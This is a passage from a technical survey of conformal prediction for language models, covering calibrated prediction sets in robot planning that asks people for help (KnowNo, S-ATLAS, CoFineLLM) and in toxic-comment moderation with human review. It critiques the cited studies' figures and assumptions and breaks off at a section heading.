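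The target makes sense if the aim is to keep the variety of human writing. Garcés Arias and colleagues argue that cutting off unlikely tokens removes precise words that people use and makes machine text easier to detect. They found that keeping every token whose probability exceeds a small fixed minimum works better than enlarging the nucleus. With a minimum of 0.0003, the sets averaged 91 tokens and missed 4.2% of human choices, compared with 86 tokens and 8.8% for the nucleus. The rule has no coverage guarantee, but conformal calibration could set the minimum by using 1 − p as the score instead of the cumulative score.

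Several human answers per context would make a better test of prediction sets than one. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) uses 55 short English passages in which people guessed the next word at 2,687 points, with about 40 people per point. Researchers can therefore compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human choices. They could also use such data to check whether a set contains most people's guesses in a given context, which a single recorded token cannot show.

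Covering human variety may be the wrong aim for tasks with right and wrong answers. A conformal set usually grows when the model is unsure, which makes sampling a wrong step in a calculation more likely, and a single wrong step can make the final answer wrong. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) recommends restricting the choice of tokens instead. One of its rules takes only the most probable token when confidence is low, and another keeps only tokens whose estimated chance of being correct is above a threshold.

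## Language-model planning: when to act and when to ask

A language model's mistakes can do more harm when it controls a robot, which may put a metal bowl in a microwave before anyone can stop it. Asking a person about every step would prevent most such mistakes, but the robot would save little work. With conformal prediction, the robot acts when its prediction set contains exactly one action and otherwise asks a person. Researchers judge these systems by their success rate and their help rate, the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks for help.

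### How KnowNo works

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, which they believe was the first method to use conformal prediction for planning from language.

1. Give a language model a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. Have it propose four different next actions.
2. Add a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffle the list and letter the options A to E.
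3. Ask the model which option is right, and read off the probability of each letter.
4. Keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. As with multiple-choice questions, q̂ comes from the plain scores of the right options in the calibration tasks.
5. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, show the set to a person, who picks the right action or stops the robot.

Using letters avoids a bias against long descriptions, because the probability of a sentence is a product over its tokens and tends to fall as the sentence gets longer. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on sentence probabilities instead, the help rate for instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", rose from 79% to 100%.

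Suppose a kitchen counter holds a plastic bowl, a metal bowl and a sponge. The table gives invented probabilities for two instructions.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Plastic bowl on the stove | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Sponge in the microwave | 0.02 | 0.01 |
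| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With 99 calibration tasks and α = 0.15, the threshold is the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, an option needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be kept. The first instruction leaves two options, so the robot asks which bowl to use, while the second leaves one, so the robot acts. With α = 0.3, the threshold might be 0.65, and the robot would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking for either instruction.

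Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks and calibrated for a success rate of about 89%, so that a guarantee of 85% would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling the tasks took about an hour and a half when each had one step, and four hours when each had several.

### Plans with several steps

The steps of a task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each one as 1 minus the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct action at any step. If the correct actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.85, 0.40 and 0.70, the task's score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. KnowNo sets the threshold from these scores, and the robot applies it at every step of a new task. The worst-score method from tagging works the same way, but with words instead of steps.

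The guarantee holds even though a robot, unlike a tagger, can change its later inputs by making a mistake. A robot that has gone wrong may face situations unlike any in the calibration plans, which contain only right actions. As long as every prediction set contains the right action, the robot or its helper chooses it, and the history stays like those in the calibration plans. Once a set leaves out the right action, the task counts as a failure whatever happens next.

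### What the guarantee assumes

New tasks must come from the same source as the calibration tasks. This may not be true if a household buys unfamiliar appliances or phrases its requests differently.

The right action should also be among those the model proposes. If it is not, "an option not listed here" becomes the right answer, and the guarantee holds only because a person supplies the action. The right action can often be missing when one model plans for a team of robots. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, had GPT-3.5 propose four joint actions at each step. The list included a valid one in 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Asking for ten proposals instead of four did not help with three robots.

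The person's answers must also be correct. If a robot asks for help in 67% of tasks and people answer wrongly 5% of the time, about another 3% of tasks can fail. The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. It assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out its chosen action.

### Tests in simulation and on physical robots

Ren and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. They ran 200 trials with each of three types of instruction, which used unusual object names, vague numbers or vague directions. KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 18% of trials with unusual names, 69% with vague directions and 79% with vague numbers.

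The experiments also included three physical robots. One had two arms and received only ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pass an object that didn't say where the person stood. It succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. Another sorted toy food by a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew, and the third worked in an office kitchen. For the food and kitchen tasks, the table compares KnowNo with a version that adds options until their total probability reaches a cut-off, and with a robot that never asks for help. The help rates are the share of steps on which the robot asked for help.

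| Task and method | Right plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo (75% target) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Food, cumulative cut-off | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (85% target) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, cumulative cut-off | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but the robots often needed help. In the food task, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials and still failed about a quarter of them. The kitchen robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, which explains most of the gap between correct plans and completed tasks. With 50 food trials per method, chance alone could move a success rate by 12 percentage points in either direction.

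KnowNo's help rate was 14 percentage points lower than the cumulative cut-off's in both tasks. Ren and colleagues credit calibration for such reductions, but they had already tuned the cut-off so that it matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans. The comparison is therefore between the plain score and the cumulative score, and the plain score usually gives smaller prediction sets.

A poor model needs more help but does not lower the success rate. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. In the kitchen tasks, which were run without a physical robot, 87% of its plans were still correct, but its help rate was 86%.

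### Reasoning before choosing

KnowNo often asks about instructions that are already clear. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to reduce these questions by having the model reason about the instruction first. They collected 400 tasks with the valid options marked and had a language model explain why those options were valid. For a new task, the system retrieves the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its own explanation before it chooses. About 100 examples were enough for satisfactory results.

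The table shows their results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, some of which involved safety. The calibrated methods had an 85% target. The uncalibrated version uses the answer the model gives after reasoning. The last column includes cases where the robot chose one option although the instruction allowed several.

| Method | Success | Help rate | Asked although the instruction was clear | Wrong or overconfident when acting alone |
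|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the needless questions. As the last column shows, the 85% target is not the accuracy of the robot's unaided decisions.

The uncalibrated version did better than the calibrated one on every measure except the help rate, which was slightly higher. It doesn't let the user choose a success rate in advance, but a test on new tasks can still support a guarantee. With 193 successes in 200 independent tasks, the exact binomial bound puts the true success rate at 93% or more with 95% confidence. That bound requires the same assumption about new tasks as conformal prediction. The stronger reason to calibrate is that it lets the user choose between a higher success rate and fewer questions.

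Coverage also doesn't limit how many bad options a set contains, so a helper who trusts the set could pick an unsafe action. In a separate test with only safety-critical tasks, 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe action, compared with 6% for the uncalibrated introspective version.

### Teams of robots

Planning for a team of robots as a single unit becomes impossible as the team grows. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. In S-ATLAS, a system by Wang and colleagues, the robots choose one after another, each with access to the earlier choices, so fifteen robots need only 15 × 28 = 420 probabilities per time step. Calibration uses the lowest probability of a correct action across all robots and steps, so the guarantee covers the whole mission.

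S-ATLAS was tested on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5, the success rate was 94.6% for a 90% target and 96.6% for a 95% target, and the robots asked for help on 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively. With the older and weaker Llama 2 7B, they asked for help on 25% and 40%. In a smaller test with two robots, Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, S-ATLAS had a help rate of 8%, compared with 30% for joint planning.

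These help rates are measured per decision, and a team makes many decisions in a mission, so they are not directly comparable with KnowNo's rates, which look far higher. Ten robots acting over five time steps make 50 decisions, so a rate of 4.4% would mean about two questions per mission.

S-ATLAS can also try a different order of robots before it asks a person, which resolved two of five uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if the calibration tasks also vary the order. However, S-ATLAS tries new orders until every prediction set contains one action. This favours small sets, and the calibration does not reproduce that selection. The main tests did not use this feature, so their success rates do not measure its effect.

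### Translating instructions into logic

Other planners work from a formal description of the task. Linear temporal logic is a language for such descriptions, with symbols for "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□) as well as "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1" becomes

◇(kitchen_2 ∧ p_bottle_3) ∧ □¬living_room_1,

where p_bottle_3 means that the robot picks up bottle 3. A separate program can then find a route that satisfies the formula.

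*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one piece at a time. It asks GPT-4o for the next piece ten times and uses each answer's share of the ten responses as its probability. If several pieces pass the threshold, DeepSeek V3 produces its own set, and only the pieces in both sets remain. If there is still more than one, the system asks a person. Calibration uses the lowest share that either model gave to a correct piece anywhere in the formula, so the guarantee covers the combined system.

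| Target | One model: success, formulas needing a person | Two models: success, formulas needing a person |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3%, 30% | 94.4%, 0% |
| 97% | 97.0%, 36% | 96.8%, 2.5% |
| 99% | 98.2%, 36.5% | 99.2%, 4% |

The second model answered most of the questions that would otherwise have gone to a person, while reducing the success rate little or not at all. The experiment averaged ten runs of 20 test instructions each, too few to distinguish a 98% success rate from 99%, but the reduction in human help is much too large to be chance. The guarantee covers only the translation, so the robot can still fail to carry out a correct formula.

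### Training the planner to ask less

All of these methods leave the language model unchanged. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead fine-tune it to produce smaller sets. Their training loss for one step is

−log p_y + λ · σ(T(p_y − δ)) · max(0, p_r − δ).

Here p_y is the probability of the right action, p_r is the probability of the strongest wrong action, and δ is the threshold probability for entering the set. The first term is the usual one and rewards a high probability for the right action. The second, weighted by λ, penalises a wrong action that enters the set. The factor σ(T(p_y − δ)) is close to 1 when the right action is in the set and close to 0 when it is not, so training focuses on accuracy first and set size later. The threshold changes as the model learns, so the procedure recalculates δ at regular intervals.

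The experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, trained on 4,000 missions in a grid world with six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Before training, the model needed help at every step. Training with an earlier loss designed for image classifiers never improved on this, because the model began with confident wrong answers, and that loss gave it almost no signal for correcting them. The table compares the new loss with ordinary fine-tuning.

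| Target | Ordinary: help rate, missions without help | CoFineLLM: help rate, missions without help |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7%, 76.3% | 1.0%, 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2%, 60.0% | 4.4%, 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7%, 41.2% | 9.7%, 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4%, 37.8% | 13.3%, 38.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, reducing the help rate at the 95% target from 100% to 12.7%. The new loss helped further, though hardly at all at the strictest target.

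Success was also well above the 85% target, at 96% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97% with the new loss. Under the coverage theorem, it should be only slightly above 85% when no scores are tied. Ties, or missions with several right routes, could explain the excess. Either way, the robot probably asked more often than the target required, and a tighter threshold might change the gap between the two methods.

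### One instruction, several right actions

"Bring me a cola" may mean that either a Coke or a Pepsi will do. For such tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whichever acceptable action has the highest probability. The guarantee is then that the set contains this action, not every acceptable one. If the set contains both drinks, the robot asks an unnecessary question.

In a task with several steps, the guarantee also requires the person to pick the acceptable action that the model ranks highest, because the calibration plans always take that action. KnowNo therefore shows the options in order of probability. If the person picks a lower-ranked acceptable action, for example because they prefer a different drink, the guarantee no longer strictly applies to the remaining steps.

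"Put the soda in the drawer" is ambiguous if there are two drawers and the person has one in mind. In one of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, the prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot would have acted without asking. The person did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. A marginal guarantee permits this kind of bias. If 20% of instructions don't specify which drawer, and the person means the lower one in half of those cases, a robot that always picks the top drawer fails in 10% of all tasks. It can still meet an 85% target if it does well on the rest. Separate thresholds for clear and ambiguous instructions would prevent this, but the system would first have to tell them apart.

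Liang and colleagues tried to cover the complete set of valid actions, treating each combination of options as one possible answer. In principle, this approach suits ambiguous instructions better, but the prediction sets were so large that it performed worse than ordinary calibration.

People sometimes disagree about what an instruction means. Sundarsingh and colleagues describe a robot told to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass. The delivery could start before or after the robot reaches street 4, and the two readings produce different formulas. The team chose one as correct and counted the other as an error. They note that the success rate may fall if the robot's users read such instructions differently from the people who labelled the calibration data.

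### How far the evidence carries

In most of these tests, the calibration and test tasks came from the same list or generator, so good coverage is weak evidence that coverage would hold in a home where the objects and people change. KnowNo's simulated table, for example, always had three blocks and three bowls in the same three colours.

The few tests on new scenes are more informative. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, again with an 85% target. It succeeded on 85% of them with GPT-4 Turbo and 80% with GPT-3.5. CoFineLLM was tested in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars instead of keys and boxes. It succeeded in 98.1% of 80 missions, above the 95% target, with a help rate of 6%. Both results are encouraging, but the types of task stayed the same, and success in the grid world was already well above target before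 the objects and grid size changed.

The language models are also well out of date as of late 2026. Newer models may need less help, but each would need its own calibration.

The method isn't specific to robots, so a software agent that edits files or sends emails could label its possible next commands with letters in the same way. The main difficulty would be the length of the tasks, since these tests used short plans and misses add up over steps as they do over the words of a sentence. To keep the same guarantee for a task with hundreds of steps, the agent would need a threshold that admits less probable actions, so it would stop to ask more often.

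## Toxic-language detection: the studies that exist

Most online comments are harmless, so an average error rate is a poor measure of how well a classifier finds toxic ones. The Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset contains about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform, written between 2015 and 2017. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that 7.93% of them are toxic. A program that labels every comment non-toxic would be right 92% of the time on this dataset but would miss every toxic comment.

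### How 92% coverage can hide every toxic comment

Ordinary conformal calibration does not correct this. Suppose a useless classifier gives every comment the same 8% probability of being toxic. Under the plain score, a non-toxic comment's true label scores 0.08 and a toxic comment's scores 0.92. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.08, because more than 90% of the calibration comments have that score, so every prediction set contains only "non-toxic". Coverage is 92% and the average set size is exactly one, so the classifier looks excellent on both of the usual measures.

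Class-conditional calibration gives "non-toxic" a threshold of 0.08 and "toxic" a threshold of 0.92. Every prediction set now contains both labels, so the system passes every comment to a person, and the user can see that the sets are still useless.

As with any rare label, the threshold for "toxic" is based on few examples. A random sample of 1,000 Jigsaw comments includes only about 79 toxic ones. A team can add toxic comments to the calibration set without affecting the other threshold, as long as the added comments resemble the toxic comments the system will receive.

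### Limiting false flags

In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates use toxic comments to illustrate a one-sided guarantee. They calibrate on non-toxic comments only, using toxicity scores from Detoxify, a publicly available classifier. The system flags a new comment if its score exceeds the usual conformal threshold. With α = 0.1, it flags at most 10% of new non-toxic comments on average, if they are exchangeable with the calibration comments. In the tutorial's test, it caught 70% of the toxic comments.

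The phishing filter described earlier uses the same design. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) uses it to detect machine-written text, calibrating on human-written text.

The 10% limit applies to the share of non-toxic comments that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. The difference matters when toxic comments are rare. Among 10,000 comments with the same proportion of toxic comments as the Jigsaw data, 793 would be toxic and 9,207 non-toxic. If the tutorial's rates held, the system would flag 555 of the toxic comments and 921 of the non-toxic ones, so 62% of its flags would be wrong.

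Class-conditional calibration adds a second threshold, which limits the share of toxic comments missed. Suppose catching 90% of toxic comments requires a lower threshold, which 30% of non-toxic comments also exceed. The two thresholds then divide the 10,000 comments as follows.

| Prediction set | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 921 | 555 |
| Both labels | 1,841 | 159 |
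| Non-toxic | 6,445 | 79 |

Coverage is 90% for each class. Moderators would read the 2,000 comments with both labels, of which only 159 are toxic. If the system automatically removed the comments labelled only "toxic", most of the removals would still be mistakes. Class-conditional coverage limits how many toxic comments the system misses, but only a better classifier can make its flags much more reliable without increasing that number.

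### A moderation system with two reasons for review

Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a full moderation system around DistilBERT. They gave the model two outputs, one for toxicity and one for the amount of disagreement among the people who labelled the comment. They define disagreement as

d = 1 − 2 · |a − 0.5|,

where a is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. If seven of ten called it toxic, d is 0.6, and it is the same if only three did. An even split gives 1 and a unanimous vote gives 0.

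For each new comment, the system works as follows:

1. Build a prediction set for the toxicity label with a 90% target.
2. Build an interval for the disagreement, also with a 90% target.
3. Send the comment to a moderator if the set contains both labels or the upper end of the interval exceeds a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, accept the classifier's label.

To measure disagreement reliably, they kept only comments with at least ten annotators, which left 315,685 for training, 33,611 for validation and 38,855 for testing. They trained three versions of the two-output model, each using a different method to learn to predict disagreement. The table compares these with a model that predicts only toxicity. "Wrong in review" is the share of comments with two-label sets that the classifier would have misclassified on its own.

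| Model | F1 | Ordinary calibration: coverage, wrong in review | Class-conditional: coverage, wrong in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 71.6 | 90.1%, 40.8% | 90.0%, 35.3% |
| Two outputs, cross-entropy | 72.2 | 90.0%, 40.8% | 89.9%, 35.3% |
| Two outputs, squared error | 72.5 | 89.8%, 41.1% | 89.9%, 36.4% |
| Two outputs, disagreement in 20 bins | 71.9 | 89.8%, 42.0% | 89.7%, 36.5% |

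Coverage is on target, since chance alone could explain the small shortfalls. The second output improved the F1 score by less than one point. The paper gives one result per model and doesn't report how results vary between training runs, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

With class-conditional calibration, the classifier had misclassified a smaller share of the reviewed comments, and the F1 score on comments with a single label in their set rose from about 0.81 to 0.83. Most likely, this method sent more comments to review, including many that the classifier had already labeled correctly. Class-conditional calibration is meant to protect the coverage of toxic comments, but the study reports only overall coverage for this method, so the results do not show whether it did.

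The printed formula for this method also appears to be wrong. It includes a label in the set when the label's *probability* is at or below the threshold, which would favour unlikely labels. The standard rule includes a label when its *score*, 1 − p(y|x), is at or below the threshold for that label. Coverage near 90% suggests that the code used the standard rule.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tried conformal risk control. The results were almost identical, as expected, because risk control reduces to ordinary calibration when each text has exactly one true label. They call the loss a false negative rate, but it counts a missing "non-toxic" label as heavily as a missing "toxic" one. To limit the share of toxic comments missed, they would have had to calibrate on toxic comments alone.

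### Does the guarantee hold for this system?

The same validation comments were probably used both to decide when to stop training and to calibrate. Training stopped when the loss had not improved for two epochs (passes through the training data). The paper does not specify which data this loss came from, but the data came in only three parts, and the part used for calibration is called the "validation/calibration dataset". If the same comments were used for both steps, the coverage theorem no longer strictly applies.

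*ToxLens* (2026), which predicts whether molecules are poisonous, reuses its validation data in the same way and describes its 95% level as a target, not a formal guarantee. That description would also fit the moderation system. The reuse probably has only a tiny effect there, because choosing among a few epochs using 33,611 comments allows little overfitting, and coverage on the separate test comments was close to 90%.

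The filter for ten annotators is a bigger concern. It raised the share of toxic comments from 7.93% to 38.52%, so the remaining comments are not typical. If a single threshold covered 95% of non-toxic comments and 82% of toxic ones, overall coverage would be 90% with the filtered mix and 94% with the original mix, although the system would miss 18% of toxic comments in both. Class-conditional coverage stays the same if only the mix changes. But comments that received ten annotations may also differ in content from those that received three, and then neither the overall nor the class-conditional guarantee would hold. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system on imbalanced data.

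They also removed emojis from the text before training and restored disguised swear words to their normal spelling. A platform would have to clean new comments the same way, and would need fresh calibration data if people found new ways to disguise insults.

### How much people would have to read

The paper does not report the total share of comments sent to review, but its figures allow a rough estimate. With ordinary calibration and a classifier that is less than 90% accurate, no set is empty, so every classifier error either counts as a miss or goes to a moderator. Suppose the classifier gets 25% of the comments wrong, which is plausible for an F1 score of 72. Misses account for 10 percentage points, so the other 15 are errors sent to review. Since about 41% of the reviewed comments are errors, moderators review 15/41, or about 37%, of all comments. The share would be 24% if the error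 rate were 20%, and 49% if it were 30%.

In the middle case, the system classifies the other 63% of comments automatically and gets about 16% of them wrong. Moderators would read more than a third of the comments, and many errors would remain in the rest.

The disagreement rule adds much more work. Villate-Castillo and colleagues set its limit to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments. With the simplest intervals, it also flagged about 56% of the unambiguous ones, so this rule alone would send at least that share of all comments to a person, however many are ambiguous. The best version caught 95% of the ambiguous comments and flagged 40–43% of the unambiguous ones, but its intervals contained the true disagreement only 79% of the time, against a 90% target.

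Conformal prediction also contributes little to this part of the system. The simplest interval sets its upper end by adding the same amount, about 0.32, to every predicted disagreement, which leaves the ranking of comments unchanged. When the limit is set to catch 85% of ambiguous comments, the rule therefore flags the same comments as the raw predictions would, apart from any ties at the top of the scale. The intervals would matter more if moderators chose a limit in advance and wanted to know how often the true disagreement might exceed it.

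Ordinary traffic would probably need less review because it contains more plainly harmless comments, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) identifies human review capacity as the main constraint. In its tests on tweets in several languages, full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave much of the hate speech online. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive without attacking a protected group. The staffing that platforms report would be too low for high moderation rates, although software could direct reviewers to the posts that matter most.

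Conformal prediction usually fixes the error level, α, and lets the workload vary. A platform with 50 moderators has a fixed review capacity and needs to choose α to fit it. It could measure the review load at several values of α on past comments and choose the smallest one its moderators can handle, but it would then need fresh calibration data to keep the guarantee exact.

### Uncertain comments and costly mistakes

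The two reasons for review can also conflict. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) separates disagreement among annotators from the penalty for a wrong decision. In its model, if a share *a* of annotators call a comment toxic, the penalty for leaving it up is *a* times the penalty for a missed toxic comment. The penalty for removing it is (1 − *a*) times the penalty for a wrongful removal, and the penalty for a review is fixed.

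Suppose these losses are 5, 1 and 0.5. Review has the smallest loss when a is between 0.1 and 0.5. A moderator should therefore review a comment that 15% of annotators call toxic, even though most of them agree that it is harmless. If 60% call it toxic, it should be removed automatically, despite the close split. A rule based on disagreement would instead send the second comment to a moderator and handle the first automatically.

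Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The model's confidence had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement (−0.04). A second measure, based on how undecided the model was when asked six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, had a correlation of 0.60. However, the model's confidence was better for predicting which automatic decisions would be costly and for reducing costs.

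These results support keeping the two rules separate, as Villate-Castillo and colleagues do. They also suggest that a platform concerned mainly with serious mistakes should give less weight to the disagreement rule. The results may not fully apply to DistilBERT, because the confidence of the specialised toxicity classifiers in Yadav's tests already tracked disagreement fairly well.

Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong and needs review. The predictor uses token probabilities, entropy and signs of why the language model is uncertain. It gave better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty estimates, including on multilingual tasks. The study does not use conformal prediction, but a conformal method could use the predictor's output as a score and add a guarantee.

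### Six kinds of toxicity

Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry used more specific labels than just "toxic" and "non-toxic". Örnbratt's master's thesis on the same approach, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025), gives detailed figures. The data are 159,571 Wikipedia comments, each of which can have any number of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. About 90% have none of these, so Örnbratt added a seventh label, "non-toxic", for them.

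He fine-tuned BERT on 60% of the comments and used separate 15% portions for validation and calibration, which avoids the possible overlap in the DistilBERT study. Each label has its own threshold, based only on the calibration comments with that label. This guarantees that the prediction sets for real threats include "threat" at the chosen rate, and it limits how often the sets for harmless comments omit "non-toxic". Nothing limits how often the system adds "threat" to a comment that isn't one.

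The thesis treats a prediction set as uncertain if it is empty or if it contradicts itself by containing both "non-toxic" and a kind of toxicity. A platform could pass these cases to a person.

Rare labels are the main difficulty, because only 62 of the calibration comments are threats. A user with one calibration set may want a limit on misses that holds with 95% confidence. Örnbratt gets one by adding a correction to the error level,

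E = α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration comments with the label and δ is 0.05. For threats, the correction is 15.5 percentage points, which he considers hard to justify where reliability matters.

This formula is more conservative than necessary. The Beta distribution gives the exact limit if the comments are independent and no scores are tied. The table compares the two limits at α = 0.05.

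| Label | Calibration comments | Limit on misses in the thesis | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 21,515 | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Toxic | 2,294 | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Obscene | 1,263 | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Insult | 1,200 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Severe toxic | 259 | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| Identity hate | 209 | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| Threat | 62 | 20.5% | 9.8% |

The exact limit for threats is almost twice the requested error level but less than half the thesis's figure. Rare labels may therefore be more usable than they appear in the thesis.

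In the tests, coverage closely followed the target. At α = 0.01, every set contained at least one label. Empty sets began to appear at α = 0.05 and were common at α = 0.2. The sets overlapped most with the true labels at roughly α = 0.05. The thesis shows set sizes as charts and does not report how many comments a person would have to review.

A second experiment used only 20% of the comments for fine-tuning and 60% for calibration. The thresholds became more stable, but the classifier was weaker. At α = 0.01, its prediction sets contained 0.2 more labels on average, and some contained all seven. The larger calibration set included 289 threats, which should reduce the correction for that label to 7.2 points, but the thesis repeats the first experiment's figure of 15.5 points, apparently by mistake.

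The thesis also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for rare labels. BERT's accuracy on "threat" was between 99.7% and 99.8%, but only about 0.3% of the comments are threats, so a program that never used the label would score almost as well. Calibrating on real threats would reveal this failure, because the program would have to add "threat" to nearly every prediction set to reach its target coverage. Örnbratt suggests automating the common labels and leaving uncertain or rare cases to people.

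### Predicting the model's own verdict

The review by Ashby and colleagues has one toxicity entry, a broader study called *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025). Ashok and May wanted to save computing time when a language model writes out its reasoning before classifying a text. They tested 27 datasets, including two Jigsaw collections of toxic comments.

The method trains a probe, a small linear classifier that takes the language model's internal state just before the model starts to write as input. The probe predicts the label the model will give. If the probe's confidence is high enough, the system uses its prediction and skips the reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced computation by 65% on average across the datasets. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset and rose slightly on average.

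The error level in this study refers to how often the probe disagrees with the language model's answer, not with the human label. If Llama wrongly labels a comment harmless and the probe predicts that answer, the probe counts as correct. The method can make moderation cheaper, but it cannot measure how many toxic comments the system misses.

The calibration step also differs from standard conformal prediction. Ashok and May choose the lowest confidence cut-off at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the validation texts it answers. If it answers 100 texts at that cut-off and gets 10 wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is 16.4%, before any correction for having tried several cut-offs. Abstention methods for question answering use such bounds because the true error rate can exceed the observed one. The 90% in this study is better understood as a tuning target, and the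 savings do not depend on it.

Class imbalance could affect this method too. If a language model labels 92% of comments non-toxic, a probe that always predicts "non-toxic" passes the 90% test, and the model never reasons about the toxic ones. A separate cut-off for each predicted label would prevent this.

### Newer work and other languages

Two recent studies use conformal-style scores to examine moderation models. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) measures bias in 11 hate-speech models across groups of annotators. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with the annotators of four moderation datasets. Neither study builds prediction sets or guarantees coverage, so neither provides evidence about error control.

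None of the studies above reports how well conformal prediction sets cover toxic comments in a language other than English. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) offers the closest guidance, though it studies general text classification with a human fallback. It recommends calibrating the cut-off for human review separately for each language, because figures pooled across languages hide the differences between them. It also advises platforms to collect more training data when a language has a high review rate, rather than lower the standard for that language.

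Setting a separate threshold for each language and toxic label would require many more rare examples. With ten languages and six labels, a platform would need 60 thresholds for the toxic labels alone, and at α = 0.05 each threshold needs at least 19 calibration comments to be finite. The system would also have to identify each comment's language first, which is less reliable for languages with little training data.

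The classifiers in these experiments are old, but this may matter less here than in question answering. Yadav measured how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A version of Detoxify trained on Civil Comments scored the toxic comment higher 97% of the time on a sample from that dataset. The best of 14 recent general-purpose models did so 90.5% of the time on a different sample of 56 comments. The comparison favours Detoxify, which was trained on comments from the same source, and the second sample is very small. A small specialised classifier is still a sensible basis for a conformal moderation system, provided that someone tests it on ordinary traffic and reports the coverage of toxic comments separately.

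## What a guarantee means when people disagree about toxicity

Coverage is measured against a particular label, which in most toxicity datasets is the result of a vote. Suppose ten people read a comment and six call it toxic. The dataset records "toxic", and a prediction set with only that label counts as correct. The set leaves out the label the other four people chose, and the guarantee does not apply to their labels.

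Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments. Annotators agree on 800 of them and split six to four on the other 200. A system returns one label per comment and matches the majority on 760 of the undisputed comments and 140 of the split ones, so its coverage of the majority label is 90%. Measured against one randomly chosen annotator per comment, its expected coverage is 760 + 140 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.4 = 868 comments, or 86.8%. On the split comments alone, it is 54%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

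The vote also depends on chance. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a panel of three will vote "non-toxic" 35% of the time. It will be unanimous 28% of the time, which hides the disagreement. Ordinary calibration remains valid, but its guarantee covers the verdict of a panel of the same size, recruited in the same way.

### How often annotators disagree

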